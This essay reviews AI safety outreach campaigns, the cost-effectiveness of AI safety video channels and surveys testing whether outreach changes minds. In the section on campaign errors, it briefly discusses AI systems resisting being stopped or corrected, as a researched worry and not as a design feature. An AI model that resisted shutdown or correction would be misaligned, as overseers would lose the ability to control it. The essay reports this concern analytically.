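Team Human's website, *#TeamHuman*, lists scams, deepfakes, surveillance, killer robots and extinction, then demands "one thing", a slowdown. The list gives people with different worries a reason to sign. One creator cited the July 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's models, another signed to protect the environment, and a third signed to fight misinformation. A slowdown would not satisfy all of them, since existing systems can already produce scams and deepfakes.

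The site describes its remedy in more detail than FLI's advertisements do. It proposes that governments track specialised chips as they track nuclear materials, and that an international body check whether countries keep to an agreement. It includes little about the research behind the fear of losing control of AI.

#### Do Not Accept

MIRI made its November film with the agency Don't Panic and planned to show it in cinemas, with outdoor advertising in New York. The forum commenter rcc welcomed the investment but doubted that the film would persuade anyone new to the subject. Neither the film nor its website defines superintelligence, and some viewers might confuse the term with "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

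The main criticism was that the film says superintelligence threatens everything people love but gives no reason to believe it. The film's emotional appeal is about extinction, which people already oppose, but its request is to stop superintelligence. Viewers who don't already connect the two have to visit the website for the argument, and the film gives them little reason to do so.

Other commenters defended the film. Caleb Biddulph thought the term was self-explanatory and that many people respond better when emotion comes first and arguments later. Seth Herd argued that any advertising was better than none, because a lack of advertisements suggests that hardly anyone cares. In reply, rcc agreed that an emotional appeal was a good idea, provided the emotion was connected to the request.

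MIRI could settle part of this cheaply by showing the film to people who have never heard of superintelligence, then asking them what it is and why it might be dangerous. If most cannot answer, one sentence of explanation would probably do more good than another week of cinema screenings.

#### What happened to public attention

Public attention to AI rose sharply in autumn 2026, but the timing makes it hard to credit the campaigns with much of the rise. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by Zvi, quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that the importance voters gave AI rose as much in one week as in the whole previous year. The increase followed the July hacking incident and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher. Even then, AI ranked 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime.

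FLI's advertisements had started seven months earlier and may have prepared people to take the news seriously. Zvi gives one example of earlier outreach working this way, though it involved one person reading a whole book. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, had become worried about extinction after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so he was ready to react when the incident happened.

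In November, a headline in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* said that the American midterm elections had favoured candidates who backed AI regulation and that safety advocates had clashed over strategy. The campaigns' effect on the elections is hard to judge, because election results have many causes and no campaign appears to have published a comparison between places where its material ran and places where it did not.

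### Errors in campaign material

Shortening an argument makes it easier to get wrong. Ekō, an advocacy group that endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, has been collecting signatures for a separate petition, *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026). The petition page states, without giving a source, that some of the most powerful AI systems now in development are "explicitly designed to resist being stopped".

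Safety researchers worry that a system will resist correction even though nobody designed it to, which is nearly the opposite of the problem the petition describes. A reader who believes the petition would blame engineers for adding a dangerous feature and might expect banning it to solve the problem. The accurate version is also more alarming, so the mistake doesn't help the campaign.

Team Human's errors are subtler. It says on its site that the signatories of FLI's superintelligence statement want no "smarter-than-human" AI until scientists and the public agree. The statement concerns superintelligence, a much higher bar. It would not cover a model that is better than most people at most things, even though such a model would be smarter than human on some definitions.

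The same page points to the more than 1,300 AI company employees who signed the letter Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to support developing technical and political tools for deliberately slowing AI down. Diario TI explains that they did not ask for the conditional ban in FLI's statement. Someone could support developing these tools without wanting anyone to use them yet.

A researcher could have caught these errors in minutes. Sponsors and campaigners should therefore make the same checks as writers of public summaries, including finding a source for each factual claim and having an outsider read the piece before publication. These checks cost little compared with distribution, and they matter more as the audience grows because a correction rarely reaches everyone who saw the original.

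### The industry's campaigns

Safety groups and industry-backed groups both pay for persuasion. In autumn 2025, Axios reported that Build American AI planned a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign (*AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*, 2025). The non-profit, an offshoot of the political network Leading the Future, wants federal rules in place of state ones.

Build American AI has also used creators. In April 2026 the marketing agency SM4 offered lifestyle influencers $5,000 for each video about China and AI, according to *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article that draws on reporting by Taylor Lorenz for WIRED. The brief included sample scripts about China taking American jobs, one ending "I'm Team USA!!!" IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* adds that the suggested topics included data privacy and national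 security.

The agency chose people with left-of-centre audiences interested in family and lifestyle content, and the videos did not disclose the funding. Tech Oversight (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, called the tactics "shady and unethical". Citing research by The Midas Project, an AI watchdog, it also accused Leading the Future of being behind a fake news site that used AI bots posing as reporters. Neither group is neutral, and Tech Oversight has endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, but the account of undisclosed payments comes from WIRED.

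| Payer | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and its affiliates | $140 million reported, mostly unspent | Elections and campaigns for lighter or federal rules |
| Build American AI | $5,000 a video | Lifestyle creators talking about China and AI |
| FLI | $8 million | American advertisements in 2026 |
| FLI | $100,000 a month, planned | Grants to creators |

The $140 million figure comes from *The Influence Machine* and is harder to verify than FLI's figures. If it is right, the industry's political funds hold about three times what FLI spent in total in 2025. But much of that money is for elections, and a political fund can spend it attacking a candidate over an issue unrelated to AI. The gap in spending on creators may be small or nonexistent. FLI's planned monthly budget would pay for 20 videos at the price SM4 offered, and nobody has published how many videos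 Build American AI bought.

The two sides also accuse each other of manufacturing public opinion. According to The Inquirer, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser and now the founder of a political fund, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI. Safety groups could best answer that accusation by publishing whom they pay, how much and for what. FLI publishes its total spending and its larger grants, which is more than its opponents have disclosed about the SM4 videos.

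### Whose opinion the audience hears

People who are paid to post on social media do not reliably disclose it, even when the rules require them to. The Mozilla Foundation found that political organisations were paying TikTok influencers in the United States, that the influencers disclosed this inconsistently, and that TikTok did not actively enforce its own rule on paid partnerships. Following American consumer-protection guidelines, the foundation counted gifts and trips as payment, as well as cash. By that definition, a month's free lodging at a bootcamp is also payment, and a fellow who posts a video about extinction from there should disclose who is funding the stay.

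Team Human says that creators received no money for joining, but that CAIS sponsors some videos on AI safety, which their makers must label as sponsored. The distinction is sensible, but a viewer who sees a sponsored video and an unpaid endorsement from the same person in the same week may not notice it.

Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese essay about who is stoking anxiety over AI, claims that a public relations firm called People First recruited creators for FLI's advertising campaign, Protect What's Human. It says the firm was looking for builders, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans. The essay is hostile to both sides, and its claim is unconfirmed. If it is true, FLI should apply its accelerator's disclosure rule to anyone a contractor recruits, because audiences cannot otherwise tell whether a teacher is speaking for a campaign or is simply worried.

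The same essay recounts a video that Sabine Hossenfelder, a German physicist and YouTuber, published on 5 September 2026. She said that a lobbying firm, which would not name its client, had offered her a large fee to warn that AI would destroy humanity. The script prescribed which papers to cite and how frightened she should look. She had little room to change it, and she refused the offer. Because the client is unknown, her account is not evidence against any particular safety group, but it is an example of the kind of contract that a creator who cares about independence should turn down.

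Clear disclosure can be simple. Woodhouse begins *Guess Who Doesn't Think Human Extinction is Sci Fi?* by telling his newsletter's readers that he works for The Midas Project and that his job is to make YouTube videos. One reader still dismissed the subject as hype for people with stock options, but readers at least knew who employed Woodhouse.

Viewers cannot tell from a sponsorship label whether the presenter agrees with the sponsor. ControlAI sponsored SciShow because it wants people to take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously. Hank Green, the YouTube star behind the programme, told The Inquirer that he takes every point of view on AI seriously but leans towards "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He added that he was a very optimistic person and that the technology was "very weird".

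Green had a reasonable defence. He said he wanted to show his audience a range of views, and on his personal channel he had recently interviewed Senator Bernie Sanders, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and critics of AI hype, all without sponsorship. A science presenter can also explain an argument fairly without accepting it. But people who watched only the SciShow episode saw just the sponsored part of that range.

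The blogger at fromjason.xyz noted that one of Green's videos relied on Anthropic, CAIS and ControlAI as sources, and he sees their warnings as part of a plan to kill open-source AI and leave the technology with a few billionaires. That motive fits ControlAI badly, since it wants governments to forbid what the leading companies are trying to build. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who criticises the company, also denies that safety advocates are trying to help the laboratories, though he thinks many are "too cozy" with them. The blogger's complaint about sources is stronger, because a video about a disputed risk needs at least one source with no stake in the campaign or the product.

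A sponsor also depends on the creator's reputation, which it cannot control. In August 2026, some of Green's viewers suspected that a chatbot had written a line in one of his videos, and he apologised publicly. Scientific American reports that a person had written the line, but Green was concerned about how heavily he had come to rely on AI earlier in the process. The episode did not involve ControlAI, but viewers who trusted Green less afterwards may also have trusted his sponsored work less.

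Sponsors and creators can deal with most of these problems in the contract. It can give the creator the final say over the script, require a list of sources, and have the presenter say in the video who paid, who reviewed the script and whether the presenter agrees with the sponsor. Green's explanation of his own doubts would take about ten seconds on air.

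## Counting the audience and the cost

A funder who pays for a video will want to know how many people watched it and how much that attention cost. In September 2025, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to answer this for ten channels in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* They called it early work on a "GiveWell for AI safety", after the charity evaluator that publishes its calculations so that donors can change the assumptions.

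Chen and Abramovitch both have a stake in the results, since Chen works on Manifund, a platform where donors fund projects, and Abramovitch makes grants through it. In his introduction to the estimates on Manifund's site, Chen wrote that AI safety videos were among the platform's most popular projects and that he wanted to know more about their impact.

### Views, minutes and subscribers

A view is one playback. TikTok plays a clip automatically when it appears in someone's feed, so a view may last only until the person swipes it away. In the comments under Abramovitch and Chen's post, Michaël Trazzi, who hosts the podcast The Inside View and posts interview clips on TikTok, gave figures for his most popular clip. It had 1.4 million views, but only about 217,000 people watched the whole clip, and about 11,000 followed his account.

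A viewer-minute is one minute of a video watched by one person. A hundred people who each watch for six seconds add up to ten viewer-minutes, the same as one person who watches for ten minutes, so a view adds little to the total if the person quickly swipes away. But the measure doesn't distinguish between watching a video and leaving it on in the background, and YouTube often starts another video automatically when one ends, even if the viewer has left the room.

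A subscriber is an account whose owner asked to see more from a channel. Subscribing is a deliberate choice, so it means more than a view, but a subscriber may never watch again. Trazzi has the impression that people who watch AI safety videos subscribe to most of the channels. If so, a combined total for those channels, like the one Team Human advertises, would count many of the same people repeatedly and greatly overstate the audience.

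Creators can also buy views. Trazzi says that some AI safety podcasts do, and suggests comparing likes with views to spot it. A video with 20,000 views and 50 likes has a ratio of 0.25%, which he says is 20 to 40 times too low for an unpromoted video. Abramovitch replied that buying views is fine because the cost already includes the advertising. He is right if the creator reports that spending. But when nearly all the views are bought, the minutes per dollar mostly reflect YouTube's advertising rates, and the audience didn't choose the video.

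### The formula

Abramovitch wanted a unit that would also reflect who was watching and what they heard. His formula is:

Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment

Dividing the result by the cost gives quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. The first three terms give plain viewer-minutes. Abramovitch used creators' own data where they sent it. For the rest, he assumed the average viewer watched 33% of a video, based on conversations with creators.

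The other three terms are judgements:

| Factor | What it measures | Normal range |
|---|---|---|
| Audience quality | How much it matters to reach this viewer, where a random person anywhere in the world counts as 1 | 0.1 to 100, mostly 1 to 10 |
| Fidelity | How much a minute of this video is worth compared with a minute of an average Robert Miles video | 0.01 to 10 |
| Alignment of message | How close the message is to the one the evaluator most wants to spread | −1 to 1 |

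Miles has made explanatory videos about AI safety for about ten years. Someone who values one minute of his videos as much as four minutes of another video should give the other video a fidelity of 0.25. An evaluator who most wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety, and thinks "pause AI" is half as good a message, should give a video about pausing an alignment of 0.5. A video that argues the opposite of the preferred message gets an alignment of −1, so a larger audience lowers its total.

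In an invented example, 100,000 people start a 12-minute video and watch a third of it on average, for a total of 400,000 viewer-minutes. Multiplying that by an audience quality of 4, a fidelity of 0.5 and an alignment of 0.75 gives 600,000 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes. If the video cost $5,000, it produced 120 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar.

Fidelity and alignment overlap. Abramovitch defines fidelity to include how important a message is as well as how clearly the video conveys it, and alignment also depends on how much the evaluator values the message. A video on a favoured subject can therefore get credit for its subject twice.

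Costs are also hard to define. Abramovitch included unpaid work at a market rate, because creators could have spent the time on something else, and subtracted income from sponsors and advertisements. For Nathan Labenz's podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he put two years of costs at $750,000 and revenue at $500,000. Dividing by the remaining $250,000 makes the podcast look three times as cost-effective as dividing by the full cost. If revenue rose to $749,000, it would look 750 times as cost-effective, and a show that broke even would have no meaningful score. Abramovitch acknowledged that Labenz's revenue "somewhat breaks my formulas". Subtracting revenue makes sense for a donor who wants to know how much donations must cover, but total cost is the better measure of how efficiently a team makes videos.

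### The channels compared

Spending varied widely. Rational Animations reported spending about $4.4 million on its animated explainers. Drew Spartz's channel Species had cost about $200,000, half of it the value of his own time. 80,000 Hours had spent $126,000 on the first full video for its new channel, AI in Context.

Michael Dickens, a commenter on the post, recalculated the ranking by views per dollar. He also published two indices that combine views with minutes. The last column below shows approximate viewer-minutes per dollar, derived from those indices and not adjusted for quality. All the figures predate the corrections creators sent in.

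| Channel | Views per dollar | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| AI in Context | 36 | 360 |
| Species | 35 | 350 |
| The Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 240 |
| FLI podcast | 35 | 170 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 140 |
| The Inside View | 7 | 60 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 32 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 30 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 20 |
| Trazzi's TikTok clips | 217 | 18 |

Trazzi's clips rank first by views, with six times as many per dollar as any other channel, but last by minutes watched. Another commenter pointed out that choosing to count minutes largely decides the comparison against short clips before anyone looks at the data.

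Abramovitch and Chen concluded that good channels produce roughly 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. They found the best results among creators who earn money from their work and in polished videos of five to 30 minutes.

For comparison, they worked out how much viewing time a dollar would buy in other ways. Paying people the global average wage of about $6 an hour to watch videos would buy ten viewer-minutes per dollar. Promoting a video on YouTube costs about three cents per 15-second view, or about eight viewer-minutes per dollar.

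A 30-second advertisement at the 2025 Super Bowl cost about $8 million and reached about 120 million Americans. That is 60 million viewer-minutes, or 7.5 per dollar, which Abramovitch and Chen round to eight. The channels' figure of 150 to 300 includes quality weights, so the two are not directly comparable. Abramovitch and Chen give the American audience a weight of three, which raises the advertisement's figure to about 22. A good channel then does seven to 13 times better per dollar, rather than the 20 to 40 times implied by the advertisement's unweighted figure.

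Even that comparison is rough. In the comments, Abramovitch suggested using income as a rough measure of audience quality, which would give the average American a weight of seven and the advertisement a score of about 52. A fidelity of 0.5, about the most he gave any channel except Miles's, would halve that score. None of these figures includes the cost of producing the advertisement.

The same unit can be used for newspapers. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, the Dutch group that places opinion articles, estimated 254 minutes of reading per dollar, before adjusting for quality. He multiplied estimated views by a reading time of 57 seconds for short articles and 123 seconds for long ones. But he based most of the views on circulation, which includes people who skipped the article, and warned that they might be too high.

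### Correcting the podcast figure

In his comments, Trazzi corrected the view count for FLI's podcast. Abramovitch and Chen had listed the podcast at 17 million views and a cost of $500,000. Trazzi pointed out that 17 million was the total for FLI's whole YouTube channel. About 12 million of those views came from three films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war, and he counted about one million for the podcast episodes.

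He also thought 33% was too high a share for podcasts. His most popular podcast episodes averaged 12%, while a good 12-minute video of his reached about 40%.

If nothing else changed, the first correction would divide the total by 17 and the second by 2.75, or by about 47 together. But the average length also changes. FLI's score of 170 viewer-minutes per dollar implies an average length of about 15 minutes, which is low because most of the views were of short films. The median podcast episode lasts 65 minutes.

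| Assumptions | Viewer-minutes | Per dollar, at $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 million views × 15 minutes × 33% | 84 million | 168 |
| 1 million views × 15 minutes × 33% | 5 million | 10 |
| 1 million views × 15 minutes × 12% | 1.8 million | 3.6 |
| 1 million views × 65 minutes × 12% | 7.8 million | 16 |

With the longer episodes, the estimate falls by a factor of about 11 instead of 47, which still moves the podcast from fourth place to last.

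The result of 16 is a better guess, but still a guess, because the 12% comes from another show, the most-watched episodes may not be of typical length, and the calculation leaves out everyone who listens on a podcast app. Labenz told Abramovitch that he gets more engagement from audio alone, and FLI may too.

Abramovitch confirmed that he had counted views for the whole channel and said that FLI had not yet replied. He could fix the mismatch by comparing the podcast's cost with podcast views alone, or by keeping all 17 million views and adding the cost of the films. FLI could resolve the question by publishing the watch time and budget for the podcast and for the films.

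The estimated viewing time per dollar for a short film connected with FLI depends heavily on which costs are included. *Writing Doom*, by Suzy Shepherd, won the $20,000 grand prize in FLI's Superintelligence Imagined contest. A commenter multiplied its 507,000 views by 27 minutes and by a third, which gives about 4.6 million viewer-minutes, or 228 per dollar of the grand prize. Dividing instead by the $70,000 FLI paid to all the winners gives 65 viewer-minutes per dollar, plus whatever the other entries added. Neither figure includes Shepherd's time or what she spent beyond the prize money.

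### Creators dispute their scores

Trazzi objected mainly to his own score, which Abramovitch and Chen had listed as 18 per dollar for his TikTok clips. He said they had undercounted the minutes by a factor of ten, and that the cost was $8,000, not $24,000, because he had worked four weeks on a grant of $2,000 a week. With those changes, he calculated a score of 389 per dollar.

Trazzi called both numbers quality-adjusted, but they appear to be plain viewer-minutes. When he later recalculated the figure as 160, he divided 4.15 million viewer-minutes by $26,000 without a quality weight and again compared the result with 18.

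Abramovitch calculated the $26,000 by applying the rate Trazzi had asked for to all 13 weeks in which Trazzi had posted about once a day, including the unpaid ones. Abramovitch argued that if unpaid work weren't counted, creators could temporarily raise their scores by not paying themselves. He had applied the same rule to Species and Doom Debates.

Abramovitch has the better argument about cost, and Trazzi was right about the minutes. The fairest figure is therefore 160, which would put the clips fifth in the table above, whereas 389 would have put them first.

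They also disagreed about how the error arose. Abramovitch said he had asked for viewer-minutes and received views, which he then multiplied by an average length and an assumed share watched. Trazzi said the request came on the day of publication, when he was away from his laptop, and that TikTok offers no easy way to look up the total. He had suggested a delay, but Abramovitch and Chen preferred to publish quickly and correct mistakes in public. Abramovitch had already criticised Trazzi's grant on Manifund as an example of wasteful spending, though he said he had planned the comparison before Trazzi asked for the money. When an evaluator has already criticised a channel's grant, it would be better for a colleague to score the channel.

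Miles proposed a larger correction. Abramovitch and Chen had estimated 31.6 million viewer-minutes for his channel at a cost of $1 million, but his own records showed 46.4 million. He estimated another 97.3 million for his appearances on Computerphile, a popular channel about computer science, and an AI research tool estimated his total grants at about $300,000. Together, these changes would raise his score from 32 to 479 viewer-minutes per dollar. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include unpaid work, which is consistent with how Abramovitch treated Trazzi. With the cost kept at $1 million, Miles's score would be 46 without Computerphile and 144 with it.

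#### Changing one weight

The quality weights can matter as much as the data. Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a weight of 12 and Rational Animations' audience a 4. He had asked roughly 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched, and everyone named Miles first. Three people said they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos.

Most of the people Abramovitch asked were at a weekly social event or at Mox, an office and events space in San Francisco. Trazzi objected that Miles comes to mind first because he was the earliest AI safety YouTuber and shows his face. Abramovitch also counted viewers' career changes as a quality of the audience, but if a video caused those changes, they are evidence that the video worked.

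The table shows how the weights affect two channels. It uses the original figures for Miles and the corrected 160 for Trazzi's clips.

| Channel and weights | Viewer-minutes per dollar | Combined weight | Quality-adjusted, per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles, audience quality of 12 | 32 | 12 | 380 |
| Miles, audience quality of 4 | 32 | 4 | 130 |
| Trazzi's clips, weights by Abramovitch | 160 | 0.1 | 16 |
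| Trazzi's clips, weights by Trazzi | 160 | 1 | 160 |

With Trazzi's weights for the clips, Miles is well ahead if his audience gets a 12 and behind if it gets a 4, so which of the two a donor should prefer depends on one judgement about who watches Miles. Trazzi's weights were no firmer than Abramovitch's. Trazzi first gave the clips a fidelity of 0.9, then halved it after another commenter doubted that anyone scrolling through TikTok takes in that much.

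Chen wrote that he and Abramovitch were more confident in the ranking than in the value of any single unit. The corrections give little support for that, because they moved one channel from last place to the middle and another from fourth to last.

Spartz suggested a more objective weight, the price advertisers pay to reach an audience. He estimated that long videos earn $3 to $10 per thousand views from YouTube's advertisements, and that sponsors pay five to ten times as much. By his estimate, a million views are worth $30,000 to $70,000 to a sponsor, so ControlAI's SciShow episode, with 1.8 million, might be worth $54,000 to $126,000. He thought views of short clips were worth a tenth to a hundredth as much. Advertisers risk their own money, so they have good reason to judge audiences carefully. But they are looking for customers, and, as Abramovitch noted, a computer science student with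 no money may matter more to AI safety than a rich property developer.

Spartz makes long videos, so his measure favours his own format. Trazzi, who was posting short clips, wanted to count actions instead of minutes. The host of Doom Debates, a young channel, wanted credit for future growth. Each may have a point, but a funder should choose the measure before asking creators for their numbers.

### Watching, learning and acting

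Dickens doubted that a viewer's hundredth minute is worth as much as the first. Abramovitch agreed that each additional minute is worth less, but only slightly less. He said he would rather have five or six million people watch for an hour than 100 million watch for two minutes. That preference implies that someone who watches for an hour, 30 times as long, is worth at least 17 to 20 times as much as someone who watches for two minutes, so later minutes could still be worth noticeably less than early ones. A funder who thinks most of the value comes from the first few minutes would discount later minutes much more, which would favour short clips.

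A commenter who makes interactive training videos raised a more basic objection. YouTube reports how long people watched, but not whether they understood anything or changed their minds. Viewer-minutes per dollar therefore measure the price of attention, and measuring its effect would take surveys or tests.

In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, his longer reply to Abramovitch and Chen, Trazzi proposed replacing the minutes with the number of times viewers do what a video asks, per view, while keeping the three quality weights. As an example, he cites a May 2025 video in which the YouTube channel Siliconversations urged people to email their representatives about AI using a tool built by ControlAI. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, a rate of at least 2.5%.

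ControlAI's video with Rational Animations had about 18 times as many views as the smaller video, but people at both organisations told Trazzi that it led to many fewer emails. If it had led to 2,000, the rate would have been 0.14%. Trazzi thinks the smaller video did better because its whole purpose was to make the request, whereas other videos put a link in the description.

Emails are easier to interpret than minutes watched, but one person may write to several representatives, and the viewers of a small channel may be unusually committed. Counting actions also favours quick requests, such as the 17-second one in the title of the Siliconversations video, over a change of career that might take years. Trazzi recognised this and suggested comparing videos only with others that do the same job, such as introducing the subject or informing people who already work on it. A funder could then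 count newcomers reached by introductory videos and emails sent by viewers of campaign videos, without converting them into one unit.

### The first AI in Context videos

80,000 Hours has published fuller accounts of its costs and results than most creators. The first full video on AI in Context retold *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how superintelligence might arrive. 80,000 Hours expected the video to get 15,000 to 50,000 views, and by December 2025 it had 8.9 million. The second video was about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". The first five rows below come from 80,000 Hours, and the last two are derived from them.

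| | *AI 2027* video | "MechaHitler" video |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, including about 450 hours of staff time | $160,000 | $174,000 |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| New subscribers | 197,000 | 50,000 |
| Viewer-minutes per dollar | 525 | 144 |
| Cost per new subscriber | $0.81 | $3.48 |

The first video had been out about three months longer, which explains only part of the difference. Even after the second one came out, the first got more views on most days. The team thinks people shared the *AI 2027* story more and that it had a stronger emotional climax.

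The score for a video also depends on when it is calculated. In September 2025 the *AI 2027* video scored about 360 viewer-minutes per dollar. By December its audience had roughly doubled and its score had reached 525, even though 80,000 Hours had raised its estimate of the staff cost from about $75,000 to $110,000. A new video that people will keep watching for a long time will look worse than an old one until its audience stops growing.

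Its average shares of 29% and 35% suggest that Abramovitch's assumption of 33% works for polished explainers. The YouTube audience was also much larger than 80,000 Hours' existing one. The organisation sent the first video to 500,000 newsletter readers, but even if all of them watched it, they would account for only a small part of the 8.9 million views.

80,000 Hours has not worked out what an hour of viewing is worth, but thinks it could be anywhere from a third to a three-hundredth as valuable as an hour spent reading its website, because viewers are less likely to be the people it wants to reach and may pay less attention. An hour of viewing the first video cost about 11 cents. On that estimate, the equivalent of an hour of reading cost between 34 cents and $34. 80,000 Hours says that even $34 compares well with its other programmes.

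It reported no count of actions. The team said it lacked good data on who was watching or whether viewers behaved differently afterwards, and it had not decided what it wanted them to do. The videos linked to careers advice and other organisations, so those organisations could at least compare visits to their sites before and after each release. Trazzi had suggested the same check three months earlier.

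At about eight viewer-minutes per dollar, the $8 million that FLI's American advertising campaign cost would buy 64 million viewer-minutes of promotion on YouTube. The *AI 2027* video received 84 million viewer-minutes for a fiftieth of the price. Advertisers have more control over their audience, and 80,000 Hours could not have known that its video would succeed. Still, if FLI wants people to understand an argument, it would need a good reason to prefer 30-second advertisements.

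### Funding the next video

A funder deciding on a grant needs to know what an additional dollar will achieve, but the published figures are averages for money already spent. They also cover only channels that lasted long enough for someone to measure them. The table leaves out creators who spent a grant and quit after three videos, although any estimate of the cost of producing a successful channel should include what they spent.

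Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* overlooks this difference. It promotes a three-month programme for 20 "emerging" creators by claiming that each dollar spent on AI safety videos yields about 120 viewer-minutes. Established channels may well achieve that, but beginners have no audience yet. Most will probably do worse, while one or two do far better.

A funder can allow for this by making several small grants and then funding more work from the creators who do well, much as Abramovitch recommends. The funder should also record the full cost of every grant, including the failures. Each contract should require the creator to report watch time, advertising spending and unpaid hours on a fixed date, perhaps six months after release. Such a requirement would have prevented most of the argument over Trazzi's score.

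## Testing whether outreach changes minds

80,000 Hours knows how long people spent watching its *AI 2027* video, but not what they took away from it. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (ChanaMessinger, 2025) gives the team's view counts and costs. When a reader asked what the videos were meant to achieve, ChanaMessinger replied in January 2026 that the team had no final measure yet, "so we don't know how much impact we're having".

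The team already tests which titles and thumbnails get more clicks by having YouTube show different ones to different viewers, and ChanaMessinger calls this testing crucial. Random assignment can also show whether a video changes minds, but people who do AI safety outreach have rarely used it for that.

### Five effects and how to detect them

Outreach can lead people to notice an issue, understand the argument, believe it, rank the issue above others, and act. A study that detects one of these effects is poor evidence of the next. The effects can also occur out of order, since someone can sign a petition without understanding it.

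| Effect | Possible measure | Design that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Whether people name AI, unprompted, among the dangers they think of | Repeated surveys show a trend. Linking it to a campaign takes a comparison with people the campaign did not reach |
| Understanding | Whether people can say why an AI system might resist being switched off | A quiz for randomly chosen viewers and for a control group |
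| Believing | How likely people think a catastrophe is | The same questions for randomly chosen viewers and for a control group |
| Ranking higher | Where AI comes in a list of political issues | A randomised experiment that asks again weeks later, when the film is no longer fresh |
| Acting | Whether people write to a legislator or apply for a job | A count of real actions in randomly chosen groups |

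Believing that AI could drive humanity extinct hardly seems to affect whether voters treat it as a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from late May and early June 2026. Twenty-seven per cent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI among their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. So about 7% of those who thought extinction likely named AI, close to the 6% among all voters, though rounding makes this estimate loose. An organisation that measured only belief in the risk would not have learned how few believers treat it as a priority.

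The cheapest way to look for a change is a before-and-after survey, which asks people the same questions before and after a film or talk. But answers also change for other reasons. People who have just watched a warning about AI can guess what the researchers hope to hear, and may say it. A person may also put the chance of extinction at 10% the first time and 15% the second without having changed their mind.

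Researchers can use a control group to estimate how much of the change would have happened anyway. They randomly assign some participants to watch something unrelated and ask them the same questions. If the viewers' average estimate rises by seven points and the control group's by two, the film's estimated effect is five points. Social pressure can still affect the answers, because only the viewers have seen the warning. Researchers can reduce it by hiding the purpose of the study, or by recording what people do as well as what they say.

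### The Existential Risk Observatory's media surveys

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes an early before-and-after study, which the Dutch group published in 2023. Its author, Alexia Georgiadis, ran ten online surveys of 50 American or Dutch adults. Each group read an article or watched a video about AI risk, from sources such as CNN, Vox and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Both before and after, participants listed the events most likely to cause human extinction in the next century and estimated the chance that AI would do so.

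Georgiadis counted an item as having raised a participant's awareness if the participant named AI only afterwards or ranked it higher than before. By that measure, individual items raised awareness among 26% to 64% of participants, with an average of 40%. Participants' average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

Georgiadis applied a similar rule to the probability estimates, counting any rise as an effect and any fall as no effect. A commenter objected that this hides people who became less worried and treats a tiny rise like a huge one. Suppose 50 people watch a film that has no effect on them. On the second form, 15 write a higher number, 15 a lower one and 20 the same, and the average stays the same. Under this rule, the film would still count as having raised awareness in 30% of viewers. The Observatory replied that the full paper also reports average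 changes, which are better evidence because falls cancel out rises.

Careless answers probably explain little of the 26% to 64%, because so few participants named AI beforehand that not many would have added it by accident. But participants had just read or watched something about AI and extinction before the same form asked them to list its causes. Naming AI shows they had paid attention, though they might not name it a week later.

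The surveys were also small. With 50 people, a result of 40% has a margin of error of about 14 points. If all ten items had worked equally well, chance alone would typically have produced a gap of about 21 points between the best and the worst. The actual gap was 38 points, so some items probably worked better than others. It's harder to say why a CNN video did especially well, and commenters disagreed over whether to credit the physicist Stephen Hawking, who features in it, or James Barrat, a documentary-maker who does most of the talking.

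In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory surveyed another 350 Americans, in seven groups of 50. The share whose awareness rose ranged from about 30% for two Fox News items to 52% for an item from The Economist. The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets have more effect. More than 80% of the people who saw items from The Economist, CNBC, CNN or Time placed some trust in the outlet, compared with about 58% for Fox News.

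These results only weakly support that theory. If all seven items were equally good, chance would typically produce a gap of about 19 points, and the actual gap was 22. The Fox News video raised the average estimate of extinction risk by about eight points, as much as The Economist did. The Fox News article and one of the two Time articles each raised it by only four. An outreach team may have other good reasons to prefer a trusted outlet, but it shouldn't choose between particular outlets based on this ranking.

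### The Harvard survey and self-reported change

Kestin and Soares used the same design, also without a control group, on people who had chosen to attend Soares's Harvard talk. Of the 89 attendees whose answers they could match, 29 raised their estimate of existential risk and six lowered it. The average estimate rose by about six points.

Random error is a poor explanation for the overall direction. Kestin and Soares calculate that a split of 29 rises to six falls is 3,734 times more likely if rises really were that much more common than if rises and falls were equally common. The calculation doesn't explain why people answered as they did, and politeness towards the speaker could produce the same split.

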